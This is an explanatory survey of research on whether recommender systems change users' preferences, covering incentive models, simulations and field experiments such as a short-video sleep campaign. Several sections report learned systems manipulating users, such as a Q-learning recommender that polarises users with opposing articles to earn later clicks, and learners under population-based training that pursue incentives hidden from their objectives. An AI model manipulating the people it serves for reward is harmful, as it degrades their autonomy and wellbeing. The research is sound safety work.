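Suppose a user always clicks 50% of cooking items but at first only 40% of political ones. Each political item raises the chance of a click on the next political item by one percentage point, up to a ceiling of 80%. A system that maximises only the next click, and estimates the chances accurately, shows cooking and gets 50 clicks from 100 items. A system that shows only politics does worse at first but ends with about 72. The two totals are equal after 21 items, so training on the total from any longer run favours politics. The advantage would disappear if the ceiling were 50%, if political items left the user unchanged, or if training counted only the next click.

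### How well the premises hold

Some users might be easier to serve than others for several reasons. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an early causal analysis of the argument, suggests that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. Carroll and colleagues add that a platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and that strong tastes may produce more engagement than neutral ones. The easiest users to serve need not be extreme. For example, a platform with an unusually good stock of baking videos could gain by making its users more interested in baking.

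Whether recommendations can move people is a question for experiments, but models can show how much depends on the user's response. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) places opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. If a user starts at x₀ and always clicks on articles with position u₀, the user's opinion settles at

a·x₀ + (1 − a)·u₀

where a is the weight of the starting opinion. With x₀ = −1, u₀ = 1 and a = 0.6, a firm opponent of a bill ends up at −0.2, close to neutral. A user who clicks less and less over time returns to −1, and one who adjusts their clicking to limit the drift can stay within a chosen distance of −1. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds the influence of friends and identifies conditions under which users are better off adjusting, even though they consume less.

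These models assume that users notice their own preference drift and want to limit it. The behavioural study of strategic clicking described earlier found that people adapt their behaviour to shape their feeds, but someone who skips a video to keep similar ones out of their feed may not be trying to protect their opinions.

The premise about training is true of only some systems. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says that companies commonly train a model to predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item, then show the items with the highest predictions. But the paper also describes a design by Maystre and colleagues that adds a "stickiness" model, which forecasts how strong a user's future listening habit with an item will be. Maystre and colleagues assume that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by helping such habits form, so a lasting change in the user's behaviour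 is part of the system's purpose.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Even if all three premises hold, a particular system may never learn to change its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigates when learning algorithms learn to do this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it receives.

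For a recommender, this shift can take two forms. The mix of users can change, for example because people whose clicks are hard to predict leave the platform, which raises accuracy even though nobody's tastes have changed. Or the same users can start clicking on different things, which is induced preference change. Neither form is necessarily harmful. A collision-warning system also changes its own data, because drivers who heed the warnings have fewer crashes.

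Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner (the program in training) if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it performs the behaviour. A myopic recommender may have a present but hidden incentive to drive away unpredictable users. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive if it has too little data to discover which recommendations would work.

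To tell these cases apart, Krueger and colleagues built tests so simple that a capable learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both averaging 0, and training penalises its squared error. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², but it is exactly 0 if the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5.

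At any single step, the best prediction is 0 for both. If σ² = 1, a learner that always predicts 0 for both has an average total error of 1 + 1 = 2. A learner that always predicts 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second has no error on the first and about 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 on the second. It does worse on the second number but better overall, because each bad prediction makes the next step easier. The incentive is present whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

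Ordinary training does not reveal this incentive because each update reduces only the current error, which rises as the second prediction moves away from 0. The benefit comes one step later, so the calculation does not include it.

The result changes with population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and an outer loop regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still updates itself on its current error alone. But if a run of high numbers pushes one learner's second prediction above 0.5, that learner has an easier first target when the outer loop compares errors. It tends to rank higher, and the outer loop copies its parameters, including the high prediction. Learners often failed the test in this way when populations were large, because a larger population is more likely to contain such an outlier.

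A second test gives the learner a choice between two actions, "cooperate" and "defect". Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The learner is supposed to consider only the current reward, so it passes by defecting. Population-based training again produced failures, even when the outer loop compared learners after every step and so never added up rewards over time.

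This happens because a learner's current and past behaviour are correlated. Suppose five learners all cooperate, and then one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so the outer loop replaces another learner with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it defected on the previous step. One step later both earn −0.5, and copies of the cooperating learners begin to replace them.

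Krueger and colleagues also found failures without any outer loop. They used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and gave future rewards no weight. The program still ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it a particular starting state and a made-up first memory. Otherwise it always defected. This failure is rare and the setting is artificial, but it shows that a program whose objective ignores future rewards can still behave as if they mattered.

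### Why context swapping stopped working

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, one step at a time. When a learner takes a loss that makes the next step easier, the benefit now goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the learner that took the loss. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

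Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender learns to predict which article each user will click. Whenever it puts an article at the top for a user, users of that type become more interested in similar articles. Users who already like the top article also become more likely to return.

With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests moved sooner and further. Better prediction might explain part of this drift, since accurate recommenders also moved interests faster in Jiang and colleagues' model. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared systems at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more change in both users' interests and the mix of users when accuracy was above 60%, and with less change when it was below. These results held only when Krueger and colleagues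 chose settings that made the mix of users change faster than users' interests.

Context swapping had no noticeable effect on the drift here. All the copies began with the same users, but different recommendations soon changed those users in different ways. After a swap, a learner was paired with users whose interests no longer matched what it had learned. Context swapping relies on the copies being interchangeable, so it is poorly suited to a system that mainly makes them diverge. When Krueger and colleagues used it without population-based training, it mostly slowed the learning.

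### Estimating the change before deployment

Carroll and colleagues tried to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users. Each user in their model has a hidden internal state, made up of current tastes u_t and anything else that affects how those tastes will change, such as beliefs about what the feed will offer. At each step, the user sees a selection of items, picks one and moves to a new internal state. The recommender has access only to the items shown and the user's choices.

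The assumed choice rule is

P(choose x) ∝ (share of x in the selection) × e^(β x·u)

where β measures how consistently the user picks items that suit them. At β = 0, the user picks at random. Under this rule, a cooking video chosen from a selection dominated by news is stronger evidence of a taste for cooking than the same choice from a balanced selection.

A neural network learns to estimate the user's next tastes from the recommender's past selections and the user's choices. Real tastes can't be observed, so the researchers train the network by using the choice rule to turn its estimate into a predicted choice and comparing that with the actual one. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they repeatedly let it make a selection, then draw a simulated choice from the network's prediction and add both to the history. Another network estimates the user's initial tastes from later choices,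 so the researchers can also estimate how the same person would have changed under a different recommender from the start.

To judge the forecasts, Carroll and colleagues compare them with "natural preference shifts", the changes under the random feed described earlier. Ideally, they would use the changes in a person who could choose freely among all the available content, but no such data exist. (Whether natural change is the right moral standard is a separate question.)

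They measure the distance between the tastes a recommender produces and a reference path, such as the initial tastes or the natural shifts, by scoring the chosen items twice:

D = Σ (x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^ref)

If a political video scores 0.8 under the user's current tastes but would have scored 0.2 under the reference tastes, choosing it adds 0.6 to D. The penalised objective subtracts two such distances from engagement, one for the initial tastes and one for the natural path:

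engagement − ν₁D(initial) − ν₂D(natural)

With ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3, this is proportional to the sum of the chosen items' scores under the user's current, initial and natural tastes. Carroll and colleagues trained this equally weighted version.

They tested it on simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle, starting at around 130°. These users gradually developed tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. The researchers made users choose most consistently when their tastes were near 270°, with a smaller peak at 80°. More consistent choices produce more engagement, so the system could gain by moving users to 270°. Under random recommendations, tastes drifted mostly toward 80°. The long-horizon system moved them toward 270°, and the myopic system did so much less.

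| System | Score by current tastes (engagement) | Score by initial tastes | Score by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system had the highest engagement, but the items users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty removed most of this effect and cut the long-horizon system's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a platform would probably consider it very large, since the new recommenders described earlier brought live gains of less than 2%. A weaker penalty would presumably reduce engagement less.

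The distance measure can be negative, unlike an ordinary distance. For the penalised long-horizon system, the distance from initial tastes is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, while a user whose tastes never changed would have a distance of 0. The objective can therefore reward some changes in taste over no change, as long as the chosen items suit the old tastes better than the new ones.

These results rely on access to the simulated users' true tastes, which no platform has. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-horizon systems on the learned model of users instead, the penalty still worked. Judged by true initial tastes, the penalised system scored 5.61 and the unpenalised one −1.24. But the learned model overestimated the sum of the unpenalised system's three scores, giving 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36. For the penalised system, the estimate was 15.15 and the true sum 15.52. The model ranked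 the two systems correctly, but its error was larger for the one that changed users more, where a safety check most needs to be accurate.

Carroll and colleagues simulated their users, and they expect real people to change in more complicated ways. Their method requires a known rule for how users choose, although it tolerated some error in that rule. They also chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users, and they note that not every real setting is like this. The experiment shows that this incentive can be strong enough to matter and that a penalty can counter it, but it does not measure how often either happens on real platforms.

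*Constructive Alignment* (2026) turns the idea of a reference path into a budget. It compares a person's expected preferences under a proposed system with those under a baseline system, and limits both the total difference over time and the largest shift in any one step. If the preferences are hidden, it compares what the person would do in a fixed test situation. This relies less on an assumed choice rule, but someone still has to choose the baseline and the size of the budget.

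### Polarising users to earn later clicks

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the system moved users toward tastes that were easier to satisfy. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a less direct strategy, in which the system first showed users content they disliked. They use "user tampering" to mean a recommender influencing users' opinions as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement.

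They distinguish systems that could learn to tamper from systems that do. Tampering is learnable if the system can affect users' hidden interests and raise its expected reward by doing so. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. Researchers can test for this in a simulation by training the system again with the influence switched off, but a platform can't do that with real people.

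Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation gives a recommender 30 chances to show a user a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever the system shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Left-wing articles have the mirror-image effect on right-wing users, and centrists don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, though they describe it as greatly simplified.

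If the factor is always 1.2, a system that shows the strong left user only left-wing articles gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If it starts with four right-wing articles, it gets only 0.4 clicks from them on average, but they raise the chance of a click on left-wing articles to the ceiling of 0.75. The remaining 26 articles then bring an average of 26 × 0.75 = 19.5 clicks, for a total of 19.9.

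The system, trained by Q-learning with almost full weight on future rewards, learned a strategy of this kind. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their responses to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It simply matched the tastes of the centrist user, whom it could not influence. The same pattern appeared with four users who had not been part of the training.

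Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a simpler policy that made random recommendations for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. It earned similar rewards, which they take as evidence that safer policies could do nearly as well. But ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, and with a factor of 1.2, three such articles would raise the strong left user's 40% to 69%. The simpler policy doesn't exploit tampering by their definition, because it would behave the same way if users never changed. Much of its reward may still come from users it polarised by accident. A fairer test would compare both systems with one that never shows opposing articles to partisan users, and report how far opinions moved under each.

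The paper acknowledges that real platforms have many more sources, more varied users and outside events that also change people's minds. It uses basic Q-learning because that method provably converges on the best policy for a problem this small, and it leaves open whether the deep-learning versions that companies use would find the same strategy.

### Tests with real data

More recent studies use data from real platforms, but mostly to build simulators. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) trains and tests recommenders on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. The recommenders train on clicks simulated by one set of models and are scored with a separate table of predicted ratings. The table holds one rating for each pairing of user and video, so a recommender cannot raise its score by changing someone's tastes, which is the behaviour the incentive argument is about. The test can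 still measure whether long-horizon training improves a session of up to 30 videos.

*Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) uses another simulator built from the same platform's logs, with 27,077 users and more than 1.4 million interactions. The simulator generates responses from a user's profile and recent history. The researchers found that its predicted clicks varied little from one user to another, so a system tested there would have little to gain from moving people between types, even if it could gain from doing so on the real platform. The logs may be more useful, because Kuaishou inserted randomly selected videos into ordinary feeds. This random exposure can help researchers estimate how seeing a video affects later choices, an effect that the platform's own selections would obscure.

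Companies have also tested reinforcement learning on live users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) collects published results from YouTube, where altering individual parts of the system changed watch time by less than 1%. For one key comparison, YouTube published watch time and the number of videos viewed but no measure of how varied the recommendations were. Another published result is a plot covering five days. Such results can show that a system increased engagement, but not whether it served existing tastes better or changed them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a lasting change in a feed that is ambiguous in the same way. A live system kept recommending differently after a temporary boost to one category ended, because it had learned from users' responses to the boost.

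In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had yet to be measured. In a talk at Cambridge, *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Carroll (2023) still left open whether recommendations are enough to manipulate people and whether real systems act on the incentive to do so. The newer simulators and the YouTube results don't settle either question.

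### Whether short-sighted training is enough

If the problem comes from rewarding later engagement, the obvious solution is a myopic system, which is rewarded only for immediate engagement. In the cooking-and-politics example, such a system never starts showing politics if its estimates are accurate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Bob dislikes conspiracy content, so the system scores −100 for the first item it shows him. That item turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. If showing him no conspiracy content scores 0, influencing Bob raises the system's total only when it counts more than two steps.

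Removing that reward does not remove the other causes of induced change. The myopic system in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation still pulled users toward 270°, and the feedback loops described in the previous section occur without any incentive.

Short-sighted training can also create new problems because it ignores future harm. For example, a sensational video might earn a click today but leave the user less interested in everything the platform offers tomorrow. Long-horizon training would count that lost interest against showing the video, but short-sighted training would not. The 2024 paper shows more generally that shortening the horizon can remove some incentives to influence people and introduce others.

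Longer planning can even help if the objective penalizes harm. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) compared policies for users with changing preferences. The objective was the click probability minus 100 times the probability of harm. On one dataset, the best policy had a click rate of 81% and a harm rate of 5.5%, compared with 49% and 16% for uniformly random recommendations. This result suggests that a random feed is not necessarily safe, though it is perhaps a convenient reference for natural change.

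Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that a company may train every model on immediate clicks and still select for long-term effects. For example, it might run 20 myopic recommenders for three months, keep the ones with the highest total engagement and use them as the starting point for the next round. This resembles population-based training, with the company's product tests as the outer loop. If one version happens to make users easier to please, the company may keep it without knowing why it did well. This selection would be much slower and noisier than in the simulations because a company compares far fewer versions, but examining the training objective alone would not reveal it.

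Short-sighted training also loses the benefits of long-term planning. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier paper by Carroll's group, argues that such training artificially limits a system's capabilities while still allowing unwanted shifts. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise for platforms that also serve creators and society. The parts of the system that represent those groups would plan ahead, but the part that represents the user's engagement would not.

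*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to let a recommender plan for the long term without rewarding it for changing its users. The designer marks some part of the world, such as users' preferences, as "delicate". Training then calculates each recommendation's future reward as if those preferences had developed as they would under a default action. In the cooking-and-politics example, a political item would earn credit for its own click but not for later clicks that came from making the user more political. The system could still plan around other things, such as how much bandwidth its recommendations will use.

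The calculation needs a causal model of how preferences change, because experiments alone cannot isolate these effects beyond a single time step. It removes the incentive to shift people's preferences, but a system trained this way may still shift them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add the condition that preferences must be "stable", meaning that unintended influences are unlikely to change them for the worse. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically about what they see, but they describe proving stability as an open problem.

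## Field experiments on how live recommenders relearn

An A/B test lets a platform measure relearning without assuming a rule for how users respond. The platform randomly assigns users to two versions of its product and compares the groups. Natural preference change should affect both groups equally, so a lasting difference comes from what the platform did. Because most field experiments record only what the system served and what users did with it, the difference could still be either estimate drift or induced preference change.

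### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

The fullest evidence comes from a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Luo, Yao and Zhang, compares 100,000 users in the campaign group with 100,000 in a control group.

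Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small constant b to the score of every reminder clip for users in the campaign group:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

The boost stopped once a clip had appeared in a user's feed, so each user received at most one boosted clip. The average feed holds about 400 videos a day, so one clip is roughly one in 3,200 videos over the eight days. In the campaign group, 18.5% of users received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group, who received one through the ordinary ranking.

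Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the four in five campaign users who never received a clip. If the clips caused the whole difference, a single clip asking people to go to bed raised late-night use by about 93% among those who received one because of the boost.

The effect also outlasted the boost. In a week-by-week analysis, late-night use was 13.8% higher in the campaign week, 6.9% in the next week and still 3.6% in the eighth week afterwards. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, but in three of those weeks the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

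### The proposed mechanism

Luo, Yao and Zhang call their explanation forced exploration. They suggest that before the campaign, the system underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and showed them too few to correct the estimate. The campaign made the system show them a celebrity video, users responded, and the system updated its estimate. This resembles the news-and-cooking feed, where the weight on a topic can't change if the topic never appears.

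Their model adds a threshold. Let θ be the user's true interest in a category and m the system's estimate, which also sets the category's share of the feed. After new evidence, the estimate becomes

m′ = (1 − ω)m + ωθ, with ω = τ / (τ₀ + τ)

where τ is the precision of the new evidence and τ₀ the precision of the old estimate. The system changes its recommendations only if m′ differs from m by more than some amount Δ, because retraining and approving a new policy is costly. Smaller differences fall in what the paper calls the "inaction zone".

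Suppose θ = 0.6, m = 0.2 and Δ = 0.1. Ordinary viewing contains little evidence about the category, so ω might be 0.1. The estimate would then move by only 0.04, too little to change the feed. If the campaign raised ω to 0.5, the estimate would move by 0.2 and the category's share would double to 0.4. The user's taste stays at 0.6 throughout, so the model describes a system correcting its estimate rather than a change in preferences.

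The model does not easily explain why use rose immediately in the campaign week. In the model, use rises because the mix of videos improves, but one clip in 3,200 barely changes the mix. Either the system relearned within days, perhaps because watching one celebrity clip led to another, or the clip affected viewers directly. The threshold is also an assumption, since the researchers could not observe what makes the platform update its recommendations.

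### Evidence for relearning

The feed stayed different after the boost ended, as we would expect if the system had relearned. The table shows how several categories' shares of the recommended videos changed relative to the control group.

| Category | Share in control group | Change in campaign week | Change in next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
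| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Cars | 2.33% | −1.47% | −1.79% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

These shifts are small. Games, for example, rose from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. Oddly, games gained more than celebrity entertainment, the category the campaign promoted, and kept the gain while celebrity entertainment lost more than half of its own. Luo, Yao and Zhang explain the pattern by similarity. Across 38 categories, those that had appeared most often alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most.

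Part of this has a simpler explanation. The platform's scores depend on the time of day, and campaign users spent more time on the app at night. If games and anime score well at 2 a.m. and books do not, the daily mix would shift without the system learning anything new about users. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations.

The conversion rate, the share of recommended videos that users played, rose in almost every category, with no clear relationship to how similar the category was to celebrity videos (p = 0.23). If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been concentrated in celebrity videos and similar ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the system got better at choosing videos within each category. But conversion would also rise in every category if users had simply become keener to watch.

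Differences between users provide the weakest evidence. The researchers divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content the system had recommended to them before the campaign. Celebrity content's share of the feed rose by 1.13% in the second-highest group, 1.71% in the third-highest, 0.62% in the two lowest, and hardly at all in the highest. The researchers argue that the middle groups had the most room for correction, but none of the differences from the highest group was statistically significant. They also counted each user's days as separate observations, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

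### Rival explanations

Luo, Yao and Zhang argue that neither novelty nor persuasion would produce effects that last for weeks and extend to games and anime, because novelty would cause a burst of interest in the clips themselves and persuasion would fade as people forgot the message. They also considered whether the celebrities had strengthened people's attachment to the platform as a whole. Live-stream viewing did not increase, and the short-video recommender does not control it. This counts against the explanation but does not rule it out.

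Habit is harder to rule out as an explanation. The researchers argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns, whereas the feed changed across many categories. But someone who stays up watching videos for a week may keep doing so, and the effect was largest and lasted longest in late-night use. This new habit could then change the mix of videos by changing the time of day when people watch. In that case, the system would have been responding to a change in users' behavior that the campaign had caused.

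Spillovers between the groups also complicate the comparison. The platform trains shared parts of its model on everyone's behaviour, so the campaign may have changed the control group's feeds too. The researchers conclude that their estimates are lower bounds, but they expect the spillover to be small, partly because only 10% of the platform's users were in the campaign group. Anything the system learned from pooled data would reach both groups, so most of the difference between them must come from what it learned about each user individually. For most recipients, that learning would have started from their response to a single clip.

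A more direct test of taste would have shown both groups the same randomly chosen videos, at the same hours, after the campaign. Different responses from the campaign users would have meant that their tastes had changed, while similar responses would have meant that the lasting difference came from the system's choice of videos.

### Facebook and Spotify

Kalimeris and colleagues accompanied their theorem about growing preferences with a Facebook test that reduced users' exposure to a category. They selected users for whom borderline videos (here, mild nudity that broke no rules) averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For half of these users, the system multiplied the ranking score of every such video by 0.1. The test lasted three weeks and had about 37,000 users in each arm.

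Both groups saw similar amounts of borderline content at the start, and the treated group then saw progressively less than the control group. Likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The gradual decline could mean that the system was relearning, since users who see fewer borderline videos click on fewer of them. But the score penalty applied throughout and would have reduced exposure even if the system had learned nothing. The researchers could have separated the effects of relearning and the penalty by removing the penalty and checking whether exposure stayed low. Luo, Yao and Zhang were able to make this kind of check because the sleep campaign ended. The rise in interactions suggests that these users had been getting more borderline content than suited them.

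An older experiment at Spotify is a useful comparison because Spotify computed the recommendations from earlier data and did not update them during the test. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, half of them saw ten podcasts that a neural network chose based on their music history. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

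Personalised lists increased podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who played at least one podcast, the variety of categories each person heard, measured by entropy, was 11.5% lower. Differences between people's listening grew by 6%. This pattern is the reverse of the diversity paradox. The 11.5% figure compares different sets of people, because personalisation also drew in new listeners. In a later version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues estimated an 11.3% drop among people who would have listened under either list.

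The personalised group also played 10% more podcasts from parts of the app that the experiment had not altered, such as search. Their tastes may have changed, or they may have been searching for the next episode of a show they had found on the list. After the test ended, the effects shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. Holtz and colleagues infer that two weeks of exposure had no lasting effect on what people sought out or on what Spotify's other algorithms recommended to them.

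The sleep campaign may have had lasting effects because its recommender could relearn, while Spotify's list could not. The two experiments fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they also differ in the medium, the users and the kind of intervention. Researchers could test it by running the same campaign on two copies of one system and letting only one of them learn from the results.

### Exploration on purpose

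Some platforms deliberately use exploration to find interests their systems have missed. On Dewu, a Chinese shopping app, engineers gave 10% of users an extra source of recommendations based on their searches over the past 30 days. According to *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), two measures of novelty rose by 4.6% and 4.9%, and the app's other sources of recommendations soon picked up the new interests. This is the kind of relearning that Luo, Yao and Zhang propose. Many of these interests were probably new only to the system, since the extra source drew on users' own searches.

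*ConAlign* (2026) describes a recommender that corrects for bias in its training data. Engineers at Kuaishou tested it using a similar measure, the number of categories in which each user had given enough positive feedback over seven days. That number can rise because people develop new interests or because the feed starts offering things they would always have liked. The system raised the number of daily users by 0.069% (95% interval 0.01% to 0.13%).

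Exploration does not always help. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) tested a way for the shopping platform Taobao to revive items that the model had scored highly in the previous 30 days but never shown. When the engineers filled the same slots with random items, engagement fell and users discovered no more than before. The sleep campaign's gains may therefore have depended on an unmet demand for celebrities, and forcing another category into the feed might have achieved nothing.

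Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, studied a slower benefit of exploration on a Google short-video platform. When they reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos, about 50% more videos went on to earn high totals of positive reactions within three months without that help. In a separate four-week test, hiding a random part of the catalogue reduced the number of satisfied daily users, and the loss grew over time. The researchers conclude that exploration helps users by increasing the supply of good videos, although adding new videos may not help as much as removing established ones hurts.

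In a six-week test of a different exploration method, users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics. Su and colleagues suggest the system was helping people discover new interests. As at Kuaishou, though, the count would rise whether people developed new interests or the system first detected ones they already had.

### What a short A/B test misses

A one-week test would have detected the rise in late-night use during the sleep campaign, but not that the rise lasted two months or that games kept their larger share of the feed. The platform might have blamed the clips, stopped showing them and considered the problem solved.

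For many product changes, short tests are still a good guide. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that tests typically last from three days to three months, and that effects rarely change direction later. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months. But the evidence is selective, because long tests are expensive and companies usually stop a test early when its effect is very large.

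Changes to content quality are one exception. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's level after three months. When Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years. Either the system or the users could have caused these reversals, and total activity can't show which.

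Running a test for longer does not reveal the full gain from retraining if the two groups share a model. Suppose a new ranking rule raises viewing by 2% directly, and by another 5% once the shared model has trained entirely on data collected under the rule. If 10% of users get the new rule, about a tenth of the training data comes from it. Assuming the gain from learning is proportional to that share, both groups gain about 0.5% from the shared model. The measured difference is still 2%, while a full launch would raise viewing by 7%.

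*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of error symbiosis bias and reports signs of it on a large live recommender. The platform had boosted recently published content in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the boost, engagement with the boosted content was higher where viewing had previously overlapped more with viewing in the boosted countries. This suggests that the system had applied what it learned in the boosted countries to the others.

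A platform can avoid the sharing by training a separate model for each group, but each model then has less data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that this is a particular problem when the test group is small. If the groups differ in size, the smaller one may do worse only because its model has learned from less data. Brennan and colleagues describe a partial remedy from earlier work, which is to compare two equal-sized groups and leave everyone else out of the analysis. Both models are then equally short of data, but neither performs as it would after a full launch.

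## Experiments on whether people's tastes and opinions change

Researchers can separate a change in people from a change in their feeds by randomising what people see and then asking everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ, something about the people has changed. But people's answers can change without their tastes changing, as laboratory work on ratings illustrates.

### Ratings that move toward the prediction

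In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues pointed out that recommenders learn from people's opinions and that people tend to conform. A site that displays a predicted rating may therefore influence the opinion it is about to collect. When people rated films they had already seen, their ratings shifted toward the prediction on the screen.

Hazy memory could explain that result, since someone who barely remembers a film may take the number as a hint. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) asked for ratings straight after viewing. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most of them saw a rating out of 5 that a recommender supposedly expected them to give, but the number was actually 1.5 or 4.5, chosen at random. People who saw no number gave the episode an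 average rating of 3.22.

| How the researchers presented the number | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode, as the prediction of a recommender | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode, as the prediction of a recommender | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, as a tentative guess by a system still in testing | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

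Psychologists call this anchoring, where a number someone has just seen pulls their judgement toward it. The second row is the most informative about taste, because a number that appears after the episode can't have changed how much anyone enjoyed watching it. It still moved the ratings almost as much, so the number seems to have its effect when people turn an experience into a score.

Adomavicius and colleagues conclude from the third row that people give less weight to a system they consider unreliable. That is plausible, but each group had only about 30 people. The difference between the gaps of 0.70 and 0.25 has a standard error of roughly 0.35, so it could easily be due to chance.

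A second experiment, with 197 people, used a real recommender for television shows and raised or lowered some of its predictions by 1.5 stars. People who saw raised predictions rated shows 0.52 stars higher than people who saw lowered ones, after adjusting for the original predictions. People who saw the unaltered prediction gave ratings much like those of people who saw none. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for each star the researchers added to or subtracted from the prediction, compared with about 0.17 for television in the second experiment.

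Displayed ratings also affect how much people offer to pay. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, a later review by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), describes experiments in which people named their own price for digital songs, up to 99 cents. Each extra star in the predicted rating they saw raised their offer by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. Someone who offers more may be treating the rating as information about quality, without liking the song any better. To address this ambiguity, *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, also asks users what they expect of films they have not seen. This is meant to separate the effect of learning about a film from the effect of simply encountering it.

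The displayed number appears to cause the bias. The same group found no discernible bias in people's later ratings after showing them a list of top recommendations without ratings, but the bias returned when the list included predicted ratings. Other people's average ratings shifted judgements about as much as personal predictions did. Social feeds rarely show predicted ratings, so anchoring is probably a bigger problem for shops and film sites, though a visible count of likes might have a similar effect.

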